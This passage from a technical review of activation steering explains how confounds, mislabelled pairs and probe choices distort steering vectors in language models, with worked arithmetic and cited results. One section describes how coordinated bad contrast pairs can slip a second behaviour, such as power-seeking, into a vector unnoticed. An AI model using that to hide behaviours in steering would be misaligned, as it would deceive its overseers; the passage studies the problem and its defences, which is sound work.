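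3. Subtract the average scatter of the other classes from the target's, after multiplying it by a weight r: A = S_t − r·S̄. A larger r penalises directions in which the other classes vary.

4. Find the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are the k perpendicular directions along which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the others.

5. Project δ onto those k directions and discard the rest. With the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix W, the steering vector is v = WWᵀδ.

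A small example shows the effect. Let the first coordinate be the concept and the second the topic. The target's displacement is (1, 2), so its cosine with the topic is 0.89. The target examples also vary around their own average, with a variance of 1 along each axis. The examples of the other classes have a scatter of 9 along the topic and none along the concept. With r = 1,

A = [2 2; 2 5] − [0 0; 0 9] = [2 2; 2 −4]

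where a semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is about (0.96, 0.29). Keeping only that one, with k = 1, gives a vector whose cosine with the topic is 0.29 instead of 0.89. Setting r = 3 lowers it to 0.08.

If the topic never appeared in the other classes, their scatter would be zero, and the same calculation would return the original (1, 2). So the method needs other classes in which the nuisance varies. For example, if the model that wrote the pirate texts began each one with the same stock phrase, and no other class contained that phrase, the vector would probably keep it.

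The method can also remove too much, deleting part of the concept when the siblings vary along a direction that belongs to it. Anger, for instance, is partly a matter of intensity, but fear and surprise also differ from the grand mean in intensity. A high r would remove intensity along with the nuisance directions and could leave a vector for mild hostility.

The settings the researchers chose by cross-validation suggest that this risk is real. They tuned r separately for seven emotions in three models, and in 5 of the 21 cases the best value was 0, which removes the penalty on siblings. Adding more siblings also helped only up to a point. On 20 AxBench concepts, the score peaked at 0.814 with 20 other concepts in the pool and declined with 50, which the researchers attribute to noise or to concepts that overlap with the target.

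### What the method achieves

Xenos and colleagues compared their method, contrastive covariance steering, with six other steering methods in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: AxBench, TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), a test of the Big Five personality traits, and a test of seven emotions. Contrastive covariance steering scored highest of the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

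The new method made its largest relative gains on AxBench, where it scored 0.84 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary mean difference. But asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.03, and prompting also beat every steering method on AxBench in the other two models. The new method did better than prompting on the other three benchmarks. In Gemma, for instance, it scored 89.4 out of 100 on emotions, compared with 76.7 for prompting.

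Both parts of the method contributed. Projection alone raised the AxBench score of the ordinary mean-difference vector by 0.28 to 0.36 points, and it raised the grand-mean vector's score by 0.17 to 0.19. In a blind study with 23 people and 296 responses, human ratings ranked five methods in the same order as the language model judge.

Tuning accounts for some of the advantage. The researchers chose k and r separately for each concept, while most of the rival methods had fewer settings to adjust. They also picked each method's steering strength by its best score on the evaluation, which somewhat inflates all the scores. Using k = 32 and r = 1 throughout lowered the method's AxBench score by 0.14 to 0.19 points, but it still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations.

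The tokens that best match each vector illustrate a confound. For a concept about dates in programming, the ordinary mean difference in Qwen3 8B matched "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". The projected vector matched "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime", which appear in date-handling code.

Removing confounds may also help in long conversations, where a steered model's earlier replies become part of its input. An experiment on Qwen3 8B used 30 conversations of 20 turns per method and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With the mean difference, that share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. It fell from 93% to 80% with contrastive covariance steering and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. The conversations covered only five concepts.

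### When the confound is the answer label

Someone who reads the examples can see a difference in topic, but a confound in the model's answers is easier to miss because the questions in both sets can be perfectly matched. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a vector that appeared to repair a model's logic but actually made it prefer one word.

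Their model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, had to classify whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). It answered "entailment" to almost everything. It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice.

To correct this, the researchers took the mean difference between 100 contradiction questions with the right answer and 100 with the wrong one. Both sets contained the same kind of question, so the content cancelled out. However, every right answer ended in "contradiction" and every wrong one in "entailment", so the resulting vector encoded the choice between those two labels. The researchers applied it only to contradiction questions, where it raised accuracy to 100%, as any sufficiently strong push towards "contradiction"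 would.

The researchers exposed the problem with a transfer test in four steps:

1. Find related questions that the unsteered model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time. They must use the same answer labels, since a trivia question gives the model no opportunity to answer "contradiction".

2. Apply the vector to all of them, without exempting any.

3. Measure how much accuracy falls, and count how many of the new mistakes use the label that the vector was supposed to encourage.

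4. If accuracy collapses and most mistakes use that label, treat the vector as a label preference. If accuracy holds, the repair may be genuine.

On 500 entailment questions, steering reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and 298 of the answers were false contradictions. A vector built with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, reduced accuracy to 44.2%. Vectors built from a dataset of more natural sentences reduced it to 35.4% on questions the model had mastered. So the problem is not specific to averaging or artificial questions.

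Two further experiments support the same explanation. Adding a constant to the score of the favoured label gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. Because the model wrote some reasoning before its label, the researchers could also steer the two parts separately. Steering only the label reproduced the full gain, while steering only the reasoning gave no gain.

Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength restored the contradictions without harming the other answers, but their strength sweep lists perfect accuracy between 0.25 and 1.0. The collapse at the tested strength of 1.5 is therefore better established than the claim that no strength avoids it. They also propose three remedies that they did not test: balancing the labels across the two sets, projecting the label direction out of the vector, and swapping the labels in the templates.

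A label can dominate a vector's effect even when it makes up little of the vector. Gao and colleagues' vectors followed the answer letters on questions about social norms. They identified the directions along which activations most affect the choice of letter. The part of the vector along these directions contained 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect by itself. That share of squared length corresponds to a cosine of about 0.39, so a modest cosine with a nuisance doesn't show that the nuisance is harmless.

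The letter effect also persisted with other labels. When the researchers replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, a vector that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3. Reordering the rows showed that the vector followed a label's place in the series rather than its place on the page.

### Mislabelled and coordinated bad examples

Some differences between the sets come from mistakes in the examples, especially when a language model writes or labels them. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted contrast sets for six behaviours, such as seeking power and resisting changes to one's goals. They built vectors from 800 pairs in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

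The arithmetic of averages explains most of what they found. Let d be the mean difference from clean pairs and q the share of bad pairs. Replacing a share q with random text leaves (1 − q)d, because random text has no consistent difference between its two sides. Swapping the target and reference example in a share q of the pairs leaves

(1 − q)d − qd = (1 − 2q)d

With 20% of the pairs swapped, the vector keeps its direction and 60% of its length, so a higher steering strength would restore the effect. In the experiments, random text and swapped labels shortened the vectors much more than they turned them. Swapping labels weakened steering substantially only when more than about 20% of the pairs were swapped.

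Swapped pairs are also easy to look for, because their differences point away from the average. Sorting the pairs by their cosine similarity to the steering vector puts the most likely mistakes at the bottom. The vector's length alone is less informative, because any disagreement between pairs shortens it, as Braun found.

Bad examples that agree with each other are a more serious problem. If a share q of the pairs shows a second behaviour, with a mean difference of e, the vector becomes

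(1 − q)d + qe

Suppose d and e are perpendicular and equal in length, and 30% of the pairs are bad. The vector is then 0.7d + 0.3e, which has a cosine of 0.92 with d, the direction for the intended behaviour, and 0.39 with e, the direction for the other one. Steering still produces the intended behaviour, so a user might not notice the second one. Anderson and colleagues observed this pattern in many of their combinations, though in one combination the second behaviour did not appear in the two larger models.

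Steering was mostly unaffected until 10% to 20% of the pairs were bad. Repeating some of the tests with about 8,000 pairs made the results less variable but did not remove the damage.

An average that gives less weight to unusual examples can help. The researchers used the Lee–Valiant estimator, which finds a central region of the activations, gives points outside it less weight the farther away they are, and averages again. The estimator had almost no effect on clean data, and it largely restored steering when up to about 30% of the pairs were random or swapped. The other robust averages they tried were much less useful, and some found no outliers.

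The estimator was less reliable when the two behaviours were similar. Vectors for seeking wealth and seeking power had a cosine similarity of 0.77. When the researchers mixed power-seeking pairs into the wealth-seeking set, the estimator sometimes treated the wealth examples as the outliers and moved the vector closer to power. The estimator is also unlikely to remove an ordinary confound. If 90% of the target examples are about one topic, the outliers are the other 10%, which are the examples most worth keeping.

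### Building matched contrasts automatically

Matching examples by hand is slow, and for a word such as "bank" it isn't obvious what to match. *AutoLexSteer* automates the work with prompts modelled on a word-guessing game. In its example of steering from "treasury" to "bank", the model has to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account" in the target prompt and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" in the reference prompt. The first two clues fit both words and cancel in the subtraction, which holds the subject of finance constant. The last two clues in each prompt distinguish a bank from a treasury.

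GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Four filters then remove most of them:

- The first rejects lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, use vague clues such as "thing", or differ in length by more than two tokens.
- The second asks GPT-4o to check that the shared clues fit both words and that the others fit only one.
- The third trains a probe on the steered model's activations and rejects pairs that it cannot separate.
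- The fourth removes near-duplicates.

About 130 pairs remain. Without the length limit, the vector might partly encode list length. The probe only confirms that something separates the lists, which may not be the word's meaning.

The researchers tested 15 target words in Llama 3.1 8B by having the model complete sentences. A judge rated the shift towards the target word on a scale from 0 to 2. In contexts that would normally produce the source word, the steering vector averaged 0.66, compared with 0.21 for a baseline that subtracted the two words' input vectors. In unrelated contexts, where the steering vector should have no effect, it averaged 0.18.

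A vector built from one source word works poorly for others. For example, the vector from "treasury" to "bank" worked poorly where the model would have written "lender". Averaging the vectors from five source words raised the score to 0.79 in related contexts and to 0.59 for related words left out of the average. This is useful for any concept with many alternatives, because averaging over several of them covers more of what the model might otherwise write.

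The method is only partly automatic for behaviour, since the researchers chose the source words "comply", "explain" and "roleplay" themselves to steer from compliance to refusal. The resulting vector scored 1.66 on requests that the model should refuse and 0.28 on harmless ones. A vector from the usual multiple-choice pairs scored 1.36 and 0.58, so it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. This suggests that the word-guessing format removed some of the unrelated differences that the multiple-choice format leaves in, but the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

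### Remedies and their costs

Matched pairs cancel even confounds that nobody has thought of, but not those that change together with the concept, such as answer letters. Besides the labour, their main drawback is that rewriting can introduce new differences. If people write the pirate texts and a language model writes the plain versions, the vector will partly encode the difference between human and machine prose. Having the same writer produce both sides avoids this.

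Balancing makes a known nuisance equally common in both sets, so its gap is zero. It needs a label for the nuisance on every example, and it can waste data. Suppose the nuisance is a topic that appears in 90 of 100 target texts and 20 of 100 reference texts. Discarding texts until half of each set is on the topic leaves only 20 target and 40 reference texts. For a concept such as agreeing with the user, balancing also means including users on both sides of each topic.

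A two-by-two design uses all the examples by crossing the concept with the nuisance. For pirates and ships, it has four cells:

| | About ships | About cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | A | B |
| Plain English | C | D |

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, works out the algebra for this design. With μ for the average activation of each cell, the two effects are

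concept = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

nuisance = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

Each bracket in the first line compares pirate speech with plain English on the same subject, so the subject cancels. The ordinary contrast between pirate speech about ships and plain English about cooking, μ_A − μ_D, is the sum of the concept and nuisance effects, which this design separates.

The cells where only the concept or only the topic is present also show which of the two an existing vector follows. With the vector (1, 2.1) from the first example, a text with the concept but not the topic lies at (1, 0) and scores 1, while a text with the topic but not the concept lies at (0, 3) and scores 6.3. A vector meant to detect the concept should score the second text lower than the first. Lu used the same comparison to separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model believes it is correct.

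Some cells in this design are hard to fill because the combinations they require are rare or sound strange. A cell with few examples also makes the result noisier, because its average counts as much as the others. Anything that occurs only when the concept and the nuisance appear together, such as shouted orders to a crew, doesn't cancel, and half of it goes into each effect. Each additional nuisance doubles the number of cells, so a full design for five nuisances needs 64.

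Projecting out a nuisance works on a finished vector and needs no new target examples. If u is the nuisance's direction, scaled to a length of 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (u · v)u

Xenos and colleagues deleted the planted topic by projecting out its direction, u. This requires a good estimate of u, which comes from a contrast set that may have its own confounds. Projection also removes any part of the concept that lies along u. If the concept's direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the nuisance's is (0, 1), projection leaves (0.8, 0) and discards 36% of the concept's squared length. Words such as "starboard" belong to both pirate speech and ships, so removing every trace of ships from the vector may also make it worse at producing pirate speech.

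Sometimes the nuisance makes up most of the vector. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) built vectors for specific kinds of failure in a language model's medical reasoning. On average, 88% of each vector lay along a shared direction that separated incorrect answers from correct ones in general. Steering with that shared direction lowered performance by 12.1 percentage points. Projecting it out would leave only 12% of the original vector. A new contrast set that compares one kind of failure with another might not help, since a vector the researchers built that way still had a cosine of 0.86 with the shared direction.

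Contrastive covariance steering requires no labels for the nuisance, which is its main advantage over balancing and projection. However, it needs examples of several other concepts, enough activations to estimate their scatter, and some tuning to avoid removing part of the target.

### Checks on a finished vector

Swapping the reference set is an easy first check. If this alone changes the vector's direction, some of the vector came from the reference. In the example with the topic, a second reference set that mentions the topic 80% of the time would give the vector (1, 0.3) instead of (1, 2.1). The cosine between the two is 0.67, which is low enough to justify a closer look at the examples.

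Swapping the reference set doesn't reveal a confound that is equally rare in both reference sets. If neither set mentions the topic, both vectors are (1, 2.7) and agree perfectly, even though the topic component, 2.7, is the larger one. Also replacing the target set, with texts from another source or on other subjects, can reveal the confound.

Testing the vector in a format that the contrast set didn't use catches confounds in the answers. For multiple-choice questions, this means reassigning the letters, changing them to numbers and reordering the options while keeping the vector fixed. A vector meant to steer written text should also be tested on written text. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to open-ended questions, and found that multiple-choice scores and written answers can lead to different conclusions about the same vector.

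A vector should also change the intended behaviour more than any other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) applies this rule before accepting a set of prompts. Steering must change the intended behaviour, as scored by a judge that doesn't know which vector was active, at least 1.5 times as much as any other measured behaviour. The threshold was chosen rather than derived. The test would reject a vector that mainly encodes one of the other measured behaviours, but it can't detect a confound that nobody is measuring.

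The last check is to compare the vector with random vectors of equal length, because adding any large enough vector changes a model's output. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and some vectors greatly improved classification scores. But in several cases, 20 random vectors of the same length produced changes in a similar range, so those improvements were not evidence that the vectors were related to pneumonia.

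*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses stricter controls. It compares the steering vectors with random vectors of equal length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors do. Across 109 settings, the steering vectors moved the behaviour by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero.

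If a steering vector works better than a random one, its direction matters, but that direction may still represent a confound. The vector that made Llama more likely to output the word "contradiction" would easily have passed this check, because random vectors of equal length did not change the model's answers.

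## Averaging or classifying: mean differences and probes

Matching and balancing change which examples go into a contrast set, but researchers must also choose how to compute a direction from those examples. The simplest choice is the mean difference. People also often steer with a probe's direction, because probes usually detect a concept better. The two directions can be far apart, and confounds affect them in nearly opposite ways.

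### Three calculations from the same activations

The mean difference, v = μ₊ − μ₋, depends only on the averages of the target and reference sets, μ₊ and μ₋, and not on how widely the examples spread around them.

Training a probe means finding the weights w whose score for an activation h, w · h, best separates the two sets. Logistic regression finds them step by step, adjusting w until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. Linear discriminant analysis has a formula:

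w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The symbol ∝ means that the two sides point in the same direction. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same set and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, shrinks the directions in which examples vary a lot and enlarges those in which they vary little. Sadeghi and Becker note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) that if both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the probe's. Braun points out that if the variation is also equal in every direction, the probe and the mean difference coincide.

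The third calculation, principal component analysis, takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which those differences vary most. It uses the labels only to set the order of subtraction.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Both coordinates also contain the same background noise, with a variance of 1, and each has a little noise of its own, with a variance of 0.1. The within-class covariance is then

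Σ = [1.1 1; 1 1.1]

and the formula gives a probe proportional to (1.1, −1). The second coordinate holds no information about the concept, but it does measure the noise, so subtracting it from the first cancels most of that noise. With normally distributed noise, the AUROC rises from 0.75 for the mean difference to 0.95 for the probe.

The probe is a worse steering vector than the mean difference. When scaled to raise the first coordinate by 1, it also lowers the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept, by 0.91. Among target examples with an average first coordinate, the second has a standard deviation of 0.44, so the steered activation is about two standard deviations away from a typical one. Adding the mean difference does not change the second coordinate.

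Brain researchers met this problem first. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one sensor that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, giving both sensors equally large weights. A surgeon who used those weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract the signal, and call the trace the signal leaves in the data its pattern. Steering needs the pattern because it adds a signal to the activations.

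A filter can be converted into its pattern a by multiplying it by the covariance of the data:

a ∝ Σₕw

Here Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations together, including the gap between the two sets. With sets of equal size, the example gives

[1.35 1; 1 1.1] (1.1, −1) = (0.485, 0)

which again points along the first coordinate. The same result comes from computing the covariance between each coordinate and the probe's score, so the conversion needs no labels. This helps someone who has a published probe but not the examples behind it. With the examples at hand there is no reason to take the detour, because for a linear-discriminant probe the conversion just returns the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues also warn that a pattern is only as good as the filter it came from.

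Matched pairs reveal both the pattern and the filter. According to *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), in the ideal case the differences within pairs vary only along the pattern, and the sums of the pairs don't vary along the filter.

### Tests on trained models

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested this distinction in image classifiers, where they could add the concept to the images themselves. For one dataset, they printed a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions and compared activations with and without it. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, an older model, and on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the concept's true direction than the weights of a classifier trained on the activations, although the classifier separated the two sets better. The comparison favours the mean difference, because the true direction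 is itself a difference between activations, and it is an easier test than changing a model's output.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) made that test with true and false statements. It built vectors from statements about cities and used them to make Llama 2 13B label false Spanish translations as true. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labeled false statements as true with the same confidence as genuine ones. The mean difference scored 0.77 and the logistic probe 0.13, even though both classified the translations about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

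Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from the vectors' lengths. The paper scaled each vector so that adding it would give the average false statement the same score on that vector's probe as the average true one. A tilted probe needs a shorter vector to do this. In the two-coordinate example, the vector would be 0.74 long instead of 1, and it would move the concept's coordinate by only 0.55.

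Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by comparing directions at an equal side effect. They adjusted the strength of each vector until it disturbed next-token predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. They also tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number that weakens the correction for variance as it increases. In the two-coordinate example, λ = 0 gives (1.1, −1), λ = 1 gives (2.1, −1), and λ = 10 gives (11.1, −1), which points in almost the same direction as the mean difference. With real activations, λ must be positive anyway, because they have thousands of dimensions and there are usually fewer examples than dimensions, so Σ has no inverse.

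The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Detection worked best with λ near the average variance per dimension, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance. Ten layers were tested per model, and in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best detecting direction was.

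For truthfulness, the direction with λ set to the average variance shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. Much of this gap comes from the angle between the directions. Those at the probe end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and steering along them could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong within the limit on side effects, which isn't enough to make up for the angle.

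Sentiment looked like an exception only while the probe and the steering prompt used different text. The probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and an added phrase. Under those conditions, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction in between steered 27% to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the direction at the average variance fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the in-between direction kept its advantage only in Qwen. The same control had the reverse effect on truthfulness in Gemma, where removing an instruction from the prompt weakened the mean difference so much that the direction at the average variance steered 30% better. So the best detector and the best steering vector reliably differ, but the best value of λ depends on the model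 and the text.

### Shortcuts and noisy nuisances

The noise in the two-coordinate example was the same in both sets. A confound isn't, and so it enters the mean difference as well as the probe. Suppose the concept has a displacement of 1 and a variance of 1, because texts show it to varying degrees. Nearly all the target texts also share a shortcut, such as the same opening word, with a displacement of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. The mean difference is (1, 0.5). When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the probe divides each displacement by its variance:

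(1 / 1, 0.5 / 0.05) = (1, 10)

The cosine with the concept is 0.89 for the mean difference and 0.10 for the probe. The probe relies mostly on the shortcut, which is sensible for detection because the shortcut alone has an AUROC of 0.94 and the concept alone only 0.76. But steering with the probe's weights would add little besides the opening word. Converting those weights from a filter to a pattern recovers (1, 0.5), which still contains some of the shortcut, but less.

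In one of the two test systems in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), an unregularised probe (λ = 0) put 91.5% of its weight on a single direction that had a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ and almost no causal effect on the output. Ridge probes, which penalise large weights and so have an effect similar to adding λ, put their weight on directions that did affect the output.

The probe has the advantage when a nuisance varies a lot within both sets. The topic from the earlier examples, with a displacement of 3 at right angles to the concept, shows where the balance tips. Within a set where a share p of the texts is on the topic, its variance is 9p(1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero when all or none of the texts are on it. If the concept again has a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, the topic receives these weights:

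| Texts on the topic (target / reference) | Weight in the mean difference | Weight in the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 90% / 20% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 99% / 1% | 2.9 | 33 |

The probe discounts a topic that is merely somewhat more common in the target set. It exaggerates one that almost gives away the label.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on image models in *SWORDBENCH*. They steered by deleting the part of each activation that lies along a concept's vector. One test used photographs of faces, labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "bald", many of which occur together. Removing an attribute from faces that didn't have it should change nothing. With mean differences, it changed the accuracy of a classifier for "male" by 15.3 percentage points on average, probably because the vector for an attribute such as baldness also contained some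 maleness. With a linear support vector machine, a probe that separates the two sets by the widest gap, the change was 0.02 points. That result shows only that the probe's vectors were harmless, since a vector that removed nothing would score just as well.

Removing the mean difference worked better than removing the probe's direction where Zaigrajew and colleagues could measure the effect of removal directly. They had copies of the same images with and without a watermark that misled the classifier. In the two cases they report for the model SigLIP, 11% and 19% of the accuracy loss from the watermark remained after removing the mean difference, compared with 39% and 69% after removing the probe's direction. The pairs were identical apart from the watermark, so there was no other difference for the probe to correct for.

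### What principal components find

Principal component analysis can find the wrong direction even when there is no confound. Suppose the target and reference sets differ by 1 on average along the concept direction, with a variance of 0.1 within each set. Topics vary in a perpendicular direction with a variance of 2, but they are equally common in both sets, so with enough examples the mean difference contains only the concept. If target and reference texts are paired at random, each difference contains the variation of two texts. The average squared difference is then 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 along the concept and 2 × 2 = 4 along the topic, so the first principal component is the topic. If the two texts in each pair share a topic, the topic term drops to 0 and the first component is the concept.

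Unlike the mean difference, the method therefore needs matched pairs, and a concept with no opposite often has none. When Zaigrajew and colleagues paired the face photographs at random, the first principal component detected the attributes with an average AUROC of only 0.56. With the matched watermark images, removing the component left 4% and 15% of the accuracy loss, which was better than the mean difference. But on matched images with noise or blur added, removing it made the classifier less accurate than it was without the removal.

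The calculation above keeps the average of the differences. Some versions subtract it first, as principal component analysis ordinarily does, and these fail even on perfect pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) considers the ideal case in which every target activation equals its partner plus the same vector. Subtracting the average then leaves only zeros, so the first component is undefined.

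Xenos and colleagues used a version of principal component analysis that keeps the average difference between the two sets. It subtracts the reference set's average from each target activation and takes the main direction of what remains. A principal component has no inherent sign, so they used the mean difference to choose one. In Gemma 2 9B, this vector nearly matched the mean difference on the emotion benchmark, scoring 78.4 against 78.9. Two papers that both report "principal components" may therefore be describing quite different vectors.

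### Im and Li's comparison

Im and Li set out to explain which method should work best and then tested them under the same conditions. Their theory asks for the vector v that moves each reference activation h₋ as close as possible to its partner h₊, measured by the average squared distance:

L(v) = E|h₊ − h₋ − v|²

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = E[h₊ − h₋], the mean difference. They also show that a logistic probe whose weights start at zero takes its first training step in exactly this direction and can drift from it afterwards. Stopping training early therefore keeps the probe closer to the mean difference, much as a large λ does.

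The proof is sound, but it concerns distances between activations, not what the model writes. These distances count errors in every direction equally, even if later layers ignore some directions. Reproducing any confound also reduces the distance.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and seven behaviours, with every vector added at the same layer and the strength chosen from six values up to 3. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference had the largest effect on all seven behaviours, both when added and when subtracted. For corrigibility, adding it raised the average probability of the corrigible answer to 85.7%, compared with 79.5% for the classifier and 64.3% for the first principal component of the differences. The principal component had hardly any effect on refusal, as the average probability of the refusing answer was 64.5% when it was added and 63.0% when it was subtracted.

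Differences in vector length probably explain part of the mean difference's lead. Im and Li found that the classifier's vector for corrigibility pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and a maximum strength of 3 may not have been enough to compensate. Principal components always had a length of 1, however far apart the two sets were.

The result was less clear for written answers. GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings when the vector was added with those when it was subtracted. The mean difference made the larger change for four behaviours and the classifier for three. For corrigibility, one of those three, the classifier changed the rating by 7.6 points and the mean difference by 2.3.

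On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the wanted answer, adding the mean difference also lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. The classifier's vector raised the probability slightly for each behaviour. The theory considers only reference activations, which the mean difference moves to where the target activations are. It moves an activation that is already there past them, and a longer vector moves it further.

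### Matching the method to the confound

The mean difference is the safer choice when a nuisance, such as an answer letter or a stock phrase, nearly always accompanies the concept. It still contains the nuisance, so the examples need fixing too, and an excellent AUROC is a reason to look for a shortcut. Some correction for variance is worth trying when a nuisance varies widely in both sets of examples and can't be balanced.

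Most contrast sets probably contain both kinds, and a moderate λ can deal with both. Take the shortcut example and add a noisy topic with a displacement of 2 and a variance of 50:

| | Concept | Shortcut | Noisy topic | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Probe, λ = 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| In between, λ = 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.85 |

Adding 5 to every variance makes 0.05 and 1 nearly equal, so the shortcut gains almost nothing from being consistent. A variance of 50 changes little, so dividing by it still shrinks the topic. These numbers favor the compromise, but in Sadeghi and Becker's tests such directions didn't reliably beat the mean difference. Contrastive covariance steering did beat it in other tests. That method uses variances only to choose which parts of the mean difference to keep, and never divides by them.

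For a concept without matched pairs, it therefore makes sense to compute the mean difference first and to avoid principal components of randomly paired differences. Trying a few large values of λ takes little extra compute because they all use the same activations. A fair trial compares them on new prompts at the same level of side effects.

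## Methods that need no explicit opposite: dictionary features and optimised vectors

Mean differences and probes both start from a reference set. Sparse autoencoders and optimised vectors also depend on a comparison, though neither is trained with a reference set. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from ordinary text before anyone has chosen a concept, so someone later has to compare texts to decide which direction stands for the concept. An optimised vector is trained on target texts alone, and the comparison is between those texts and what the model would otherwise have written.

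### Dictionaries of one-sided features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = b₀ + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

The function σ sets small and negative values to zero, dⱼ is the dictionary direction of feature j, and b₀ is the same for every text. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

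so the network has to describe each activation accurately with few features. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used a dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. Only 256 of the features can be non-zero at once.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that the encoder is a filter and the decoder a pattern, in the sense that Haufe and colleagues gave those words, so the decoder's directions are the ones to steer with. They steer by clamping, which means fixing one feature f at a chosen value c, decoding, and adding back the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to rebuild. All the other terms cancel, leaving

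h' = h + (c − z_f)d_f

Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a strength that depends on the text. If a pirate feature has a value of 3, clamping it to 100 adds 97 times its direction and clamping it to 0 subtracts 3 times its direction. If the text contains no pirate speech, clamping the feature to 0 changes nothing.

Dictionary features suit one-sided concepts. A feature's value can't go below zero, so turning off a pirate-speech feature means text without pirate speech. Subtracting a mean-difference vector can push the model past that point, towards whatever lies in the opposite direction. The constant b₀ can also account for the offset that all text shares, which mean-centring has to subtract separately.

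### Choosing the feature

Training doesn't label the features. A language model can describe each one from the texts where its value is above zero, but in the AxBench paper Wu and colleagues warn that these descriptions often refer to single words and miss abstract concepts. The alternative is to identify features with labelled examples, which again requires target and reference sets.

The simplest rule compares a feature's mean value in the two sets. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) subtracts the mean on general text from the mean on target text and sets negative results to zero. This is mean-centring applied to one feature at a time.

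A made-up example shows how the rules differ. Suppose there are 100 pirate texts and 100 plain ones, and each feature always has the same value when it fires:

| Feature | Value when it fires | Fires in pirate / plain texts | Difference in means | Difference divided by spread | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 5 | 80% / 5% | 3.75 | 2.3 | 0.48 |
| Dialogue | 30 | 100% / 85% | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
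| The name "Blackbeard" | 100 | 4% / 0% | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Ships | 5 | 90% / 5% | 4.25 | 3.2 | 0.62 |

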